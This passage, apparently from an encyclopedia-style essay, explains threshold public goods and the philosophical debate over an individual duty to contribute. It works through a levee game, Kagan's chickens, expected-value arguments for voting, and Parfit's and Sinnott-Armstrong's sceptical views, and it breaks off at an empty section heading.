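# Threshold Public Goods and the Duty to Contribute

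## What a threshold public good is

A threshold public good is a shared benefit that appears only when enough people contribute to it. A village gets its flood bank if enough households pay, and a committee can take decisions if enough members turn up. If too few people contribute, those who did contribute get no benefit. Economists and game theorists study when self-interested people will reach the threshold. Moral philosophers disagree about whether each person has a duty to contribute, and what such a duty would be based on. One person's contribution often changes nothing, either because too few others contribute or because enough already have, yet if everybody acted on that thought, nobody would get the good. Some philosophers base the duty on the chance of making the difference, others on fairness to those who contribute, on taking part in what the group does, or on assurance that others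 will do their part. Some deny that anyone owes a contribution that changes nothing.

### Public goods and the two ways they fail

In economics, a public good is a benefit with two features: one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and nobody can keep any member of the group from enjoying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces the first feature to a 1954 definition by the economist Paul Samuelson and the second to Richard Musgrave a few years later. A streetlight has both features. If Bob pays for one, his neighbour Sally can walk home by its light without taking any away from him, and he cannot stop her. Fish in the open sea have only the second feature, because anyone can catch them but each catch leaves less for the next boat, while a film in a cinema has only the first, because another viewer takes nothing away from the others but the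 owner can turn people away at the door. A public good can come from anyone, so volunteers who clean up a park produce one just as a city council would.

Because nobody can exclude those who do not contribute, a person can free ride by enjoying a good that others provide without contributing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which this temptation arises: what each member gets depends mainly on how much the others contribute, contributing is likely to burden a member more than it benefits that member, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. Anyone in that position can reason that the good will be available anyway if the others produce it, and that a lone contribution will not produce it if they do not.

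When many people reason like this, things can go wrong in two ways. One is non-production, where too few people contribute and nobody gets the good. The other is free riding, where the good is produced and some of the people who enjoy it have contributed nothing. The two are easy to confuse because the same reasoning can lead to both, but nobody free rides in a case of non-production, because there is no good to enjoy.

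David Hume described the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two neighbours who own a meadow in common can agree to drain it, because each can easily find out what the other intends and each sees that the whole project will collapse if he fails to do his part. Hume thought a thousand neighbours could never manage it. They would have trouble working out so complicated a plan together, and more trouble carrying it out, because each would look for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding, the structure was already implicit in Thomas Hobbes's account of the state, and Hume made it explicit and general.

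The case of two neighbours differs from the case of a thousand partly in whether each person's contribution makes a difference. With two, each man's digging is pivotal, meaning that the group would miss the threshold without it. With a thousand, a man can tell himself that the ditch will get dug without him, or that it will never get dug at all, and he may well be right either way. Hume also mentions a difficulty unrelated to selfishness, which is that even a thousand people who would all gladly dig still have to settle who digs where.

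People can contribute to a public good by holding back as well as by working or paying, as when factories limit their smoke to keep the air cleaner. The encyclopedia entry calls these constraint cases. The argument about who owes what has the same structure in both kinds of case.

### Five ways in which contributions produce a good

Not every public good has a threshold, and a good's structure affects what one person's contribution can achieve. Most public goods fit one of five structures.

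| Structure | How contributions produce the good | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp threshold | The benefit jumps from nothing to its full size with one more contribution | A committee that can decide nothing without a quorum |
| Graded threshold | The benefit rises steeply over a range of contributions, without a single jump | Vaccination against a contagious disease |
| Simple sum | Every contribution adds its own bit | Neighbours clearing litter from a park |
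| Weakest link | The smallest contribution sets the level for everyone | Tenants who share a front door, any of whom can leave it unlocked |
| Best shot | The largest single contribution sets the level for everyone | A street in a power cut, where one call to the electricity company is enough |

Myatt and Wallace (2005), in *Production Targets and Free Disposal in the Private Provision of Public Goods*, use the example of a quorum and point out that it is a rather odd device. A meeting one member short could probably have reached some sort of decision, but the rule throws that decision away. Its purpose is to give members a reason to come, because any of them might be the one whose absence leaves the meeting without a quorum.

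Vaccination is less clear-cut. The essay *Social dilemmas*, published on the discussion site LessWrong, uses the example of a disease that cannot take hold once 90 per cent of a population have had a vaccine that blocks transmission, so the remaining 10 per cent are safe without it. The threshold is not sharp, however, because no single injection takes a town from exposed to protected. Each makes an outbreak somewhat less likely or somewhat smaller, and the effect is largest around a certain level of coverage.

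Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the walls of a besieged city to illustrate the simple sum, the weakest link and the best shot. In the simple sum, the strength of a single wall depends on the combined work of all its builders. In the weakest link, the enemy will come over at the lowest point, so the builder who does the least determines everyone's safety, and building another stretch higher is wasted work. In the best shot, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so work on the others is wasted. Varian shows that self-interested builders in the weakest-link city do best to match each other's effort up to a point, so many levels of effort are stable, from none at all to quite a lot. In the best-shot city, one builder does all the work and the rest do none.

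When contributing is a yes-or-no matter, weakest-link and best-shot goods are both threshold goods, at opposite extremes. A weakest-link good needs everybody, so its threshold is the size of the group; game theorists call this case an assurance problem. A best-shot good needs only one contributor, so its threshold is one, and this case is called the volunteer's dilemma. Most threshold goods lie somewhere between, where the group needs several people to contribute and can do without several others.

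### Ten households and a levee

Ten households live beside a river that floods, and they need a levee, an earth bank that keeps the water out. The levee goes up if at least six of them contribute. Contributing costs a household 1, which it does not get back if the levee is not built. The levee is worth 5 to each household, whether or not that household contributed, because it protects all ten. The households decide at the same time, without seeing the others' choices.

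This is a small instance of a game that Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) set out in general form in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, both with and without a refund if too few people contribute. McBride (2003) credits them with the first model of collective action as voluntary contributions to an all-or-nothing good. In their deliberately simple model, everyone knows the threshold and has the same costs and benefits, and each person contributes either fully or not at all.

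What a household gets depends on its own choice and on how many of the other nine contribute:

| Others who contribute | If this household contributes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | −1 | 0 |
| Exactly five | 4 | 0 |
| Six or more | 4 | 5 |

Suppose each household cares only about its own payoff. We then look for stable outcomes, in which no household could do better by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium.

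If nobody contributes, the outcome is stable, because a household that contributed alone would pay 1 and still get wet. If between one and five contribute, the outcome is unstable, because each contributor gets nothing for its 1 and would rather stop. With exactly five, each of the other households would also rather join, since it would give up 1 and gain 5. Seven or more is unstable too, because any contributor could keep its 1 and lose nothing. Exactly six is stable, because each contributor has 4 and would drop to 0 by pulling out, while each of the other four households has 5 and would drop to 4 by joining. So if every household makes a definite choice based on self-interest, the outcome is stable only when exactly six contribute or none does.

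There are 210 ways to pick six households out of ten, and each is an equilibrium. These are also the best outcomes for the village as a whole. Ten protected households gain 50 between them, and six contributions cost 6, which leaves 44. If all ten contributed, the total would be 40, because four of the contributions would add nothing. Palfrey and Rosenthal proved that the efficient number of contributors is always an equilibrium, with or without refunds.

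Once six villagers have paid, the levee is complete, and the four who did not pay have deprived nobody of anything. A seventh payment would be a surplus contribution, one made when enough others have already contributed, and it would leave the village 1 poorer. The common charge that free riding leaves the group with too little of the good is usually true where contributions simply add up, but it does not apply here, so if the four have done something wrong, it must be for some other reason.

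### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

Discussions of public goods often start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. A levee problem would have this structure if there were no threshold and each contribution of 1 raised the bank by an amount worth 0.5 to every household. A contributor would give up 1 and get back 0.5, whether none or all of the other nine households had contributed. Ten contributions would leave each household with 4 (a levee worth 5, less its contribution of 1), while no contributions would leave each with 0. *Binary participation and incremental provision of public goods* analyses yes-or-no contributions of roughly this sort, where each further contribution adds something to the good but less than the one before, and classes the case as a form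 of multi-person prisoner's dilemma.

With the threshold in place, a selfish household's best choice depends on what the others do, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. When exactly five others contribute, it should contribute too, because it pays 1 for something worth 5.

An all-or-nothing good can still create a prisoner's dilemma, as a two-person example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on public goods shows. Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. If both contribute, each pays 75 and gains 25. If only one contributes, that person pays the full 150 and ends up at −50, while the other listens for free. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma even though nobody can have half a radio station. The dilemma disappears if each can contribute only 75 or nothing, and a single 75 buys nothing and is lost. If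 Sally pays, Bob gains 25 by paying and nothing by refusing, so he should pay. The original dilemma arose because one person could end up buying the whole station for both, which fixed contributions with a threshold of two prevent.

Hampton (1987), in *Free-Rider Problems in the Production of Collective Goods*, objected to treating every free-rider problem as a prisoner's dilemma. According to Sollars (2003), she claimed that for "step" or "lumpy" goods, which come into being in a single step, the underlying game is a battle of the sexes, in which the players all prefer some agreed outcome to none but disagree about which one. The levee case is much like this, since all ten households prefer any of the 210 possible teams of six to no levee, but each household would most like a team that leaves it out.

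So a threshold has a mixed effect on a group of self-interested people, and Myatt and Wallace describe both sides. Where contributions merely add up, people stop contributing once giving more would cost them more than they gain, which is well short of what would be best for everybody. A target below which all contributions count for nothing can keep people contributing more, because each person's contribution is then needed to reach it. But the same target also makes it stable for everyone to give nothing, unless someone would be willing to supply the whole minimum alone. The village may get its levee or remain without one, and self-interest alone does not determine which.

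### Two motives for holding back

A household in the levee case may have two different motives for keeping its money. It may fear that too few others will contribute and its 1 will be wasted, or it may hope that enough others will contribute for it to get the levee free. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, separated these motives to test remedies for each. Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989), in *Provision of step-level public goods*, call them fear and greed. Fear concerns the top row of the payoff table, where four or fewer others contribute, and greed concerns the bottom row.

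The balance between them depends on the threshold. If all ten contributions were needed, no household could hope that the others would suffice without it, so fear would be the only motive. If one contribution were enough, nobody could lose money on a failed levee, so only the hope would remain. This fits the prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) that free riding should be least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods.

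People also dislike being taken advantage of, which is not quite the same as fearing waste. Dawes and colleagues use the word "suckered" for someone who contributes to an effort that fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding uses "sucker" for someone on whose contributions others take a free ride, which can happen even when the levee succeeds. A household that made a profit of 4 may still resent the neighbours who made 5 without contributing. A promise to return the money if the levee failed would address the fear of waste but not this resentment.

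### The chance of being pivotal

A household that doesn't know what the others will do has to decide using probabilities. Rapoport (1985), in *Provision of Public Goods and the MCS Experimental Paradigm*, derived the best policy for threshold goods under three assumptions about what a person expects the others to do. The simplest assumption here is that each of the nine other households contributes independently with the same probability p.

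A household's contribution is pivotal when exactly five of the nine others contribute. Take any particular five. The chance that those five contribute is p⁵, and the chance that the other four do not is (1 − p)⁴. There are 126 ways to choose five households out of nine, so the chance of being pivotal is

126 × p⁵ × (1 − p)⁴.

Contributing costs the household 1, and brings it an extra 5 only if the household is pivotal. On average, then, the household gains by contributing only if 5 times its chance of being pivotal is more than 1, so the chance must exceed 0.2.

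| p | Too few others: contribution wasted | Exactly five others: pivotal | Six or more others: surplus | Average gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 0.017 | 0.003 | −0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.246 | 0.254 | +0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.992 | −0.96 |

A selfish household should hold back when its neighbours rarely contribute, say at p = 0.2, because its money would almost certainly be wasted. It should also hold back when they nearly always contribute, say at p = 0.9, because the levee will almost certainly be built anyway. Contributing pays only when p is between roughly 0.435 and 0.672, where the chance of being pivotal is above 0.2. That chance peaks at about 0.26, when p is 5/9.

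Both end points are equilibria of a sort. If every household contributes with probability 0.672, each has a 0.2 chance of being pivotal (up to rounding), so each is indifferent between contributing and not, and none has a reason to change. The same holds at 0.435, but Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, explain that such a lower point is unstable. If p falls slightly below it, contributing is no longer worthwhile and p drifts towards zero, while if p rises slightly above it, contributing becomes worthwhile and p climbs to the upper point.

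Even when each household contributes with probability 0.672, the village does not do especially well. It builds the levee about 80 per cent of the time. In the other 20 per cent, there is no levee and whoever contributed loses the money. More than half the time, seven or more households contribute, so at least one contribution is surplus. Hume's neighbours face much the same risks of contributing too little or too much when they cannot draw up a plan together.

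Nöldeke and Peña prove that if the threshold stays fixed while the group grows, the chance of success in the best equilibrium of this kind falls, and that beyond a certain group size it may drop to zero. In the levee example the limit is 22 households. With 23 households and six contributions still enough to build the levee, no value of p gives a household a 0.2 chance of being pivotal. The only self-interested policy that all 23 can share is then to give nothing. Any six of them would still be better off building the levee together, but each would first have to know that it was one of the six.

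### What is prudent, what there is reason to do, and what is obligatory

All of this concerns prudence, meaning what best serves the household's own interests. On the example's assumptions, contributing is prudent if p, the chance of being pivotal, is above 0.2. This test leaves out the other nine households, each of which also stands to gain 5.

Their gain matters to a second question, whether there is some moral reason to contribute. A moral reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, and it can be weak. If a contribution might keep water out of a neighbour's house, that is presumably a reason to make it. But a household that has just lost its income also has a reason to keep its money, which may be stronger.

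Calling the contribution obligatory is a stronger claim. It means that the household would be doing wrong by not contributing, unless it had a good enough excuse, and that its neighbours would be entitled to complain. People have moral reason to do many things that they are not obliged to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* remarks that morality does not always require people to benefit others at their own expense. A household that paid twice so that a poorer one need not pay would be acting well, and few people would say that it had merely done its duty.

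The three questions can have different answers in the same case. It is prudent to contribute at p = 0.5 and to hold back at p = 0.9, but this does not show that the household owes a contribution in the first case or may permissibly hold back in the second. Holding back may also deserve different verdicts depending on whether the levee holds. If only three households pay and the river floods the village, each of the seven who held back can truthfully say that its own contribution would have changed nothing, although together they could have saved everyone. If six pay and the levee holds, the four who held back can say the same, and nobody is worse off for what they did. The six are still 1 poorer than neighbours who received the same protection, and the payoffs alone do not settle whether they have a complaint.

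## The view that a chance of being decisive creates the duty

The households that held back can say that their money would have changed nothing, but they can only say so afterwards. When they had to decide, none of them knew how many others would pay, so each was taking a chance with everyone's levee. Some philosophers think that this chance is enough to create a duty. Even a small chance of securing a large benefit for many people can have an expected value well above the cost of contributing. (An act's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.)

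This argument is consequentialist, which means it judges acts only by how good their consequences are. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, associates the standard version with Peter Singer, Derek Parfit, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan. The argument does not appeal to civic duty or to complicity in a bad result. *Utilitarianism and Voting* lists both among the popular reasons for voting that would apply even if a vote could not affect the result.

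One objection is that a sensible person ignores tiny chances. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, quotes Parfit's answer, which imagines engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. Each of the many components in a nuclear reactor might have a one-in-a-million chance, on any given day, of failing and causing a catastrophe. With enough reactors and components, the engineers would soon have run that risk a million times. So small chances can matter if the stakes are high. Anyone making the argument must also show that the stakes in collective cases are high enough to make up for the small chance.

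### Kagan's chickens

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) tries to show this with the example of a shopper deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken. He assumes that the chicken's suffering outweighs what the shopper would gain by eating it instead of a vegetarian meal. The butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens only after he has sold 25, so most purchases seem to make no difference to any chicken.

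But the shopper doesn't know how close the butcher is to his next order. As far as she can tell, she has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so on average her purchase causes 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken's worth of suffering, just as if the butcher had ordered a replacement for her chicken alone. The average is the same whatever the size of the order, because if the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, she has a 1-in-T chance of causing T chickens to suffer.

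Kagan points out that a customer makes a difference only when the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and that every customer then does, not just the 25th. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, any one of them could have prevented the order by not buying. If 67 people do, none of them could have prevented an order, not even the customer who bought the 50th chicken, because the next customer would have triggered the second order instead. Likewise, a household's payment makes a difference to the levee only if exactly six households pay.

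Kagan accepts that the objection to buying can disappear. Suppose a reliable caller tells the shopper that the butcher orders more chickens only when sales reach a multiple of 25, and that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. She then knows that her purchase would harm no chicken, so a consequentialist can't object to it unless it would encourage other people to buy more.

The levee has only one threshold, whereas the butcher reaches a new one every 25 sales, so a shopper with no idea of the day's total can still put her chance of being decisive at 1 in 25. A household by the river is decisive only if exactly five others pay. If it has no idea how many will, and thinks every number from none to nine equally likely, its chance is 1 in 10. The levee is worth 50 to the village, so the contribution is worth 5 on average and costs 1. In a group of N people who would each gain b from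 a good, the same ignorance gives each of them a 1-in-N chance of producing N × b, which is worth b on average. Everyone then ought to contribute if b is more than a contribution costs. But neighbours usually know something about each other, and that knowledge can change whether they ought to contribute.

### The impartial test on the levee

A selfish household needs a chance of more than 0.2 of being pivotal. An impartial household gives its neighbours' gains the same weight as its own, so it should contribute if

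50 × its chance of being pivotal > 1,

which means that a chance of just over 0.02 is enough. As before, suppose that each of the nine others contributes independently with probability p.

| p | Chance of being pivotal | Average gain to the household | Average gain to the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.017 | −0.92 | −0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.074 | −0.63 | +2.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.246 | +0.23 | +11.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.172 | −0.14 | +7.58 |
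| 0.9 | 0.007 | −0.96 | −0.63 |

The village gains on average if p is between about 0.21 and 0.87, a much wider range than the selfish one of 0.435 to 0.672. At p = 0.3 and at p = 0.7, a household would lose by contributing but still owes the contribution because it might benefit the other nine.

Outside the range, the duty lapses, whether the collection for the levee is almost sure to fail or almost sure to succeed. The first result seems reasonable, since few people think anyone must pay into a hopeless collection. The second is harder to accept, because it excuses people from contributing precisely because their neighbours are generous.

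If impartial households each contribute with probability 0.87, none can raise the village's average gain by changing course, and the levee is built more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for the selfish village. But if all ten households expect nobody else to pay, each is right to keep its money, and the village floods without anyone having done wrong. The blog post *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) connects such coordination problems with the work of the philosopher Donald Regan. It accepts that things can go badly even when everyone acts rightly, and treats this as a reason to expect less from moral theories rather than as an objection to consequentialism. Even so, this possibility is a serious limit on a duty that was meant to explain why the village should get its levee.

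### Voting to change the result

Elections are the best-known test of the argument, because a single vote is so unlikely to decide a large one. Barnett discusses an example from the philosopher Jason Brennan in which one candidate's victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. There are 122,293,322 voters, as in the 2004 American presidential election, and each has a 50.5 per cent chance of supporting that candidate. On these figures, the expected value of a vote for her is $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰, so it would be absurd to vote in order to change the result.

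Barnett blames the formula, the same one used above for the levee. It treats every vote as a separate toss of the same slightly biased coin. With over a hundred million tosses, the favourite's share is practically certain to be very close to 50.5 per cent, and her opponent's chance of winning or tying comes out below 10⁻²⁶⁵². No sensible forecaster would be that sure of a close race. If we change 50.5 per cent to exactly 50, the same formula makes a vote worth more than a million dollars.

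Other researchers have estimated the chance from the results of past elections. Hardly any large election has come down to a single vote, so some researchers, including Andrew Gelman, Gary King and John Boscardin, count near misses. An election with a margin of under 100 votes might count as one hundredth of an election decided by one vote. According to Barnett, many estimates that don't rely on coin tosses are on the order of 1/N, where N is the number of citizens.

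His own argument gives two conditions under which a public-spirited citizen has good reason to vote. Let b be the average benefit per citizen of electing the better candidate, c the cost of voting, and d the chance that one vote makes or breaks a tie. Such a vote is worth only half of the total benefit, because without it (or, in the other case, with it) the candidates would be tied and have equal chances of winning. The expected benefit of voting is therefore

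½ × b × N × d.

This exceeds c if b is more than twice c (the stakes condition) and d is at least 1/N (the chances condition).

The stakes condition is often easy to meet. Barnett notes that American federal tax revenue is about $10,000 per citizen each year, so a candidate who would spend it 5 per cent more efficiently is worth $500 to each citizen.

For the chances condition, he imagines a million other voters and an underdog with at least a 10 per cent chance of winning, so the favourite has at least a 10 per cent chance of failing to get a majority. Upsets are usually narrow, so he assumes that in at least half of these cases she finishes within ten points of her opponent, with between 45 and 50 per cent of the vote. (Of the twelve upsets he found in American Senate races from 2010 to 2018, only one had a margin of more than ten points.) There is then at least a 5 per cent chance that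 her total is one of the 50,000 in that range. An exact tie is the closest of these to what the polls predict, so it should be at least as likely as any of the others. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 0.05/50,000, or one in a million, which just meets the condition. For an even race, the same reasoning gives a chance of at least 5/N. In Brennan's example, a chance of 1/N makes a vote worth about $135.

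This is a good answer to Brennan, but it doesn't show that everyone should vote. *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), a blog post from the eve of that year's American election, points out that a voter can decide a state without deciding the presidency, because the winner may not need that state's electoral votes. In many states, the underdog's chance is also far below 10 per cent. If it is 1 per cent, Barnett's argument guarantees only a tenth of 1/N, and the average benefit must be more than 20 times the cost of voting. Liron and Enoch (2023) argue in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem* that Barnett moves too quickly on a key premise and that his reasoning may apply to significantly fewer real elections than he suggests, but they agree that he has shown the usual dismissal of voting to be much too hasty.

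Voters may also be wrong about which candidate is better. Someone who is 60 per cent sure, and thinks a mistake would do as much harm as a correct choice would do good, should multiply the benefit by 0.2, which is the 0.6 chance of doing good minus the 0.4 chance of doing harm. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) rightly treats this as a separate problem, since it would arise even for a voter who was certain to decide the election.

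Barnett's complaint about coin tosses also applies to the levee, because the table assumes a household knows p. Suppose it thinks p is probably 0.9 but allows a one-in-ten chance that its neighbours are less keen and p is 0.5. Its chance of being pivotal rises from 0.007 to 0.031, and the expected benefit of contributing is about 1.6, which is more than the cost. So a small doubt about the neighbours is enough to restore the duty. The view is therefore less lenient than it first seems, because a household can rarely be sure that the levee will be built without its contribution.

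### Is the better act always obligatory?

Even if contributing has the higher expected value, it may not be obligatory. Barnett concludes that someone who wants to benefit the public has good reason to vote, but he does not argue that everyone must want this. Kagan writes that consequentialists condemn acts whose expected effects are bad and hold that we should not do them. In a footnote, he says he has avoided calling such acts wrong or forbidden. Most of them turn out to do no harm, and he leaves open what exactly is wrong with doing them.

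Hedden states a rule that would let the impartial test tell each household what it is obliged to do: an act is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value. The rule is demanding. A household whose contribution would make the village better off by an average of a hundredth of a unit is obliged to contribute just as strictly as one whose contribution would add 11 units. The rule also makes some generosity wrong. At p = 0.9, a household that pays to be on the safe side lowers the village's expected total, so it acts impermissibly, although most people would call it a good neighbour.

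We could instead say that a contribution is obligatory only if its expected benefit is much larger than its cost. Suppose the benefit must be at least ten times the cost. Fifty times the chance of being pivotal must then be at least 10, so the chance must be at least 0.2. That is also the point at which contributing starts to benefit a selfish household, so the duty would require only contributions that households already had a self-interested reason to make. With a lower requirement, the duty would cover some contributions that are not in a household's own interest, but expected value alone doesn't determine how low the requirement should be.

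The argument is most convincing when p is well inside the range. At p = 0.5, a household can give the village an expected benefit of 12.3 at a cost of 1, and even someone who isn't a consequentialist can think it wrong to refuse. When p is near 0.21 or 0.87, only someone who already accepts a rule like Hedden's has much reason to see a duty.

### What the contribution costs

So far, a contribution has cost every household the same. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, show how much depends on this cost. They adapt a thought experiment of Norcross's, in which a restaurant's chocolate mousse owes its flavour to a chemical that the kitchen can get only by torturing puppies. If h is the harm to a puppy, m the pleasure of the mousse and v the pleasure of a harmless chocolate bar, a customer should choose the bar only if

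|h| × the chance that her order triggers the harm > m − v.

The right-hand side is the extra pleasure she gives up by not ordering the mousse. If the restaurant tortures one puppy for every ten orders, the harm has to outweigh ten times that pleasure, which it surely does. If it tortures one for every 100,000, the harm has to outweigh 100,000 times that pleasure, and Aylsworth and Pham doubt that we can insist she avoid so small a risk. They estimate that an average American driver has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone in the next month, and nobody tells ordinary drivers to stay at home because of it.

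The comparison is less damaging than it looks. A month of driving usually does more for people than a better dessert, and the inequality reflects this. The second restaurant's mousse is also much less harmful than the first's. Kagan's sum came out the same for every T because a larger threshold meant a larger order of chickens, but here the harm stays at one puppy whatever the threshold.

Aylsworth and Pham then calculate that a steer yields 4,560 two-ounce burgers, less some waste, while a chicken feeds only two or three people. Their model therefore implies that a consequentialist should much prefer burgers to chicken sandwiches, but it does not yield a general rule that everyone should avoid meat. They add that a man who eats a burger every Friday for thirty years is highly unlikely ever to affect a steer. This is an overstatement, because he would eat about 1,560 burgers, which on their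 own figures gives him roughly a 3-in-10 chance of affecting at least one steer, or slightly more after allowing for waste.

They are right, though, that the argument does not establish a general duty to contribute. In the levee case, suppose one household has lost its income, so that paying would hurt it as much as a loss of 5. It owes a contribution only if p is between about 0.33 and 0.77. If paying would hurt it as much as a loss of more than 13, it never owes one, because even the highest chance of being pivotal makes a contribution worth only 13. Consequentialists can welcome this result, since a duty to contribute should presumably take hardship into account. But two neighbours may then have different duties towards the same levee, and either may cease to have a duty after learning more about what the others will do.

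### Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green

Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* raises a problem that remains even when two people would give up equally much and have the same chance of being decisive. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat without air conditioning and almost never drives, but she occasionally takes her old car to the woods for a hike. Nefsky thinks that Lavish is clearly doing something wrong, given what we know about climate change, and that Green is not.

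Nefsky argues that expected value cannot support both verdicts. One drive has only a tiny chance of making climate change worse, since other people's emissions would take the atmosphere past almost any danger point a moment later anyway. If that chance is too small to outweigh the pleasure of a drive, then each of Lavish's drives is permissible. If it is large enough, Green's drive is wrong too. She stipulates that the two trips produce the same emissions and pleasure, and how often a person drives does not affect the calculation for a single trip.

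A consequentialist might reply that Green enjoys her outing more because it is rare. Nefsky answers that this need not be true, and that Green is permitted to take the trip even if it is only a small convenience. Requiring only that acts be good enough, rather than the best, doesn't help, because either both drives would meet that standard or both would fail it. Judging Lavish's whole way of life instead of each drive doesn't help either. On the usual understanding of expected value, a series of drives can be wrong only if some of the drives in it are wrong, and any of those could match one of Green's.

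Nefsky proposes an imperfect obligation, which would require people to avoid harmful acts enough of the time rather than every time. Green meets this obligation, but Lavish does not.

Consequentialists can accept that Green's drive is wrong and add that Lavish deserves far more criticism because she does the same thing constantly. Nefsky finds this implausible, but she grants that her argument probably won't persuade someone who already accepts expected value as a general guide to conduct. Consequentialists can instead say that there is a reason against Green's drive without calling it wrong. Nefsky allows that there may be such a reason, but a consequentialist who stops there has given up the claim that there is a duty.

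The dilemma matters most for things that people do repeatedly. Nefsky notes that each citizen gets only one chance to vote in a given election, and the ten households decide about their levee only once, so nobody in either case has a long record of contributing. But suppose the village collected money for repairs every spring. In the tenth year, a household that had paid nine times and one that had never paid could face the same cost and the same chance of being pivotal, and on this view they would then owe the same.

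## The view that a contribution that changes nothing is not owed

The expected-value view lets a household keep its money when the levee will almost certainly be built without its contribution, or almost certainly won't be built even with it. Sceptics about the duty to contribute hold that nobody owes a sacrifice that achieves nothing, and they think most large collective efforts call for sacrifices of this kind. One more vote, purchase or car journey nearly always changes nothing, and people often know this in advance.

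### The fifth rescuer

In one of the rescue cases in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), contributing would be a mistake. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft, and the weight of four people on a platform would raise the lift and save them all. You are one of five people available, and you can either join the other four or go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself.

Parfit concludes that you should decide whether to join a rescue by comparing what happens if you join with what happens if you don't, ignoring your share of the credit. If four others will save a hundred miners without you, and you could save ten people elsewhere, you should save the ten. Joining the four would give you an equal share of twenty lives saved, but the ten would die and no more miners would live. The comparison can also favour joining. If there are only four possible rescuers, including you, and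 all the miners will die if you leave, you should stay even if you could save fifty people elsewhere and your share of the hundred would be only twenty-five.

The fifth rescuer has something much better to do, so the case doesn't show that a surplus contribution is pointless in itself. Parfit's example of a water cart comes closer. A thousand people have each poured a pint of water into a cart bound for wounded men in a desert. The cart is full when you arrive with another pint, so adding yours would only make a pint overflow down a drain. Parfit holds that you have no moral reason to add it. More generally, he holds that nobody has a moral reason to join a group of benefactors that they believe is already too large, or would be if they joined. A group is too large if at least one member could have held back without reducing the benefit.

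On this principle, a household that believes six others will pay for the levee has no moral reason to pay, even if paying would cost it nothing. This is a stronger claim than that the reason is too weak to justify a cost of 1.

The principle depends on what people believe when they act. If you add your pint, the cart would have been full without any one of the earlier pints, too. The earlier givers still did what they ought to have done, because they had no reason to expect yours. Excuses also depend on what people believed at the time. A household that held back without knowing what its neighbours would do, and then learned that six of them had paid, was lucky, but it cannot say it knew its money wasn't needed.

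Parfit thinks that if two gunmen fire at the same moment and either shot would have killed the victim, both act wrongly, although neither alone makes a difference. So he does not reject collective duties in general, but he does give the sceptic a reply to the challenge "What if everyone did that?" He points out that a person can rationally will that nobody contributes if they know their contribution would make no difference. If only the households that knew the levee was already paid for held back, the village would still get it.

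### Political duties without private ones

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, applies the sceptical view to climate change. He surveys moral principles that might oblige individuals to cut their own greenhouse gas emissions and finds no defensible one that does. His example is driving a gas-guzzling SUV just for fun. According to Knowt's student notes, *Climate Change and Structural Emissions*, he argues in part that one person's driving, even over a lifetime, is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change. The notes add that he thinks people are obliged to urge governments to limit total emissions, but not to change their personal lives.

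He thinks the drive is open to criticism. According to a university course outline, also headed *It's Not My Fault*, he considers it morally better not to waste fuel and thinks people who don't waste it deserve praise. He allows that regular joyriders should perhaps feel ashamed, but he denies that they have broken an obligation. He is distinguishing between having a moral reason and having a duty, which makes his position less harsh than the slogan that individual emissions don't matter.

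The argument about necessary and sufficient conditions is weak, however. Climate change comes in degrees, so a drive that isn't necessary for warming to occur might still be necessary for a small part of it. In his blog post *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell finds a related mistake in Sinnott-Armstrong's claim that warming emerges only from large-scale emissions. He calls it the first-increment fallacy, which means generalising from an atypical first step in a series. The first household to pay for the levee achieves nothing by itself, but it doesn't follow that the sixth achieves nothing.

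The division between political and private duties is also hard to defend. A letter to a minister is a small contribution to a good with a threshold, since a government rarely changes its policy because of one letter. If inefficacy cancels a duty to drive less, it seems to cancel a duty to campaign as well. Sinnott-Armstrong's defender could reply that a new law would change how millions of people drive, so even a small chance of changing the government's policy is worth a lot. But this reply appeals to expected value, and anyone who judges the letter by its expected value has to judge the drive in the same way.

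### Richard and his T-shirts

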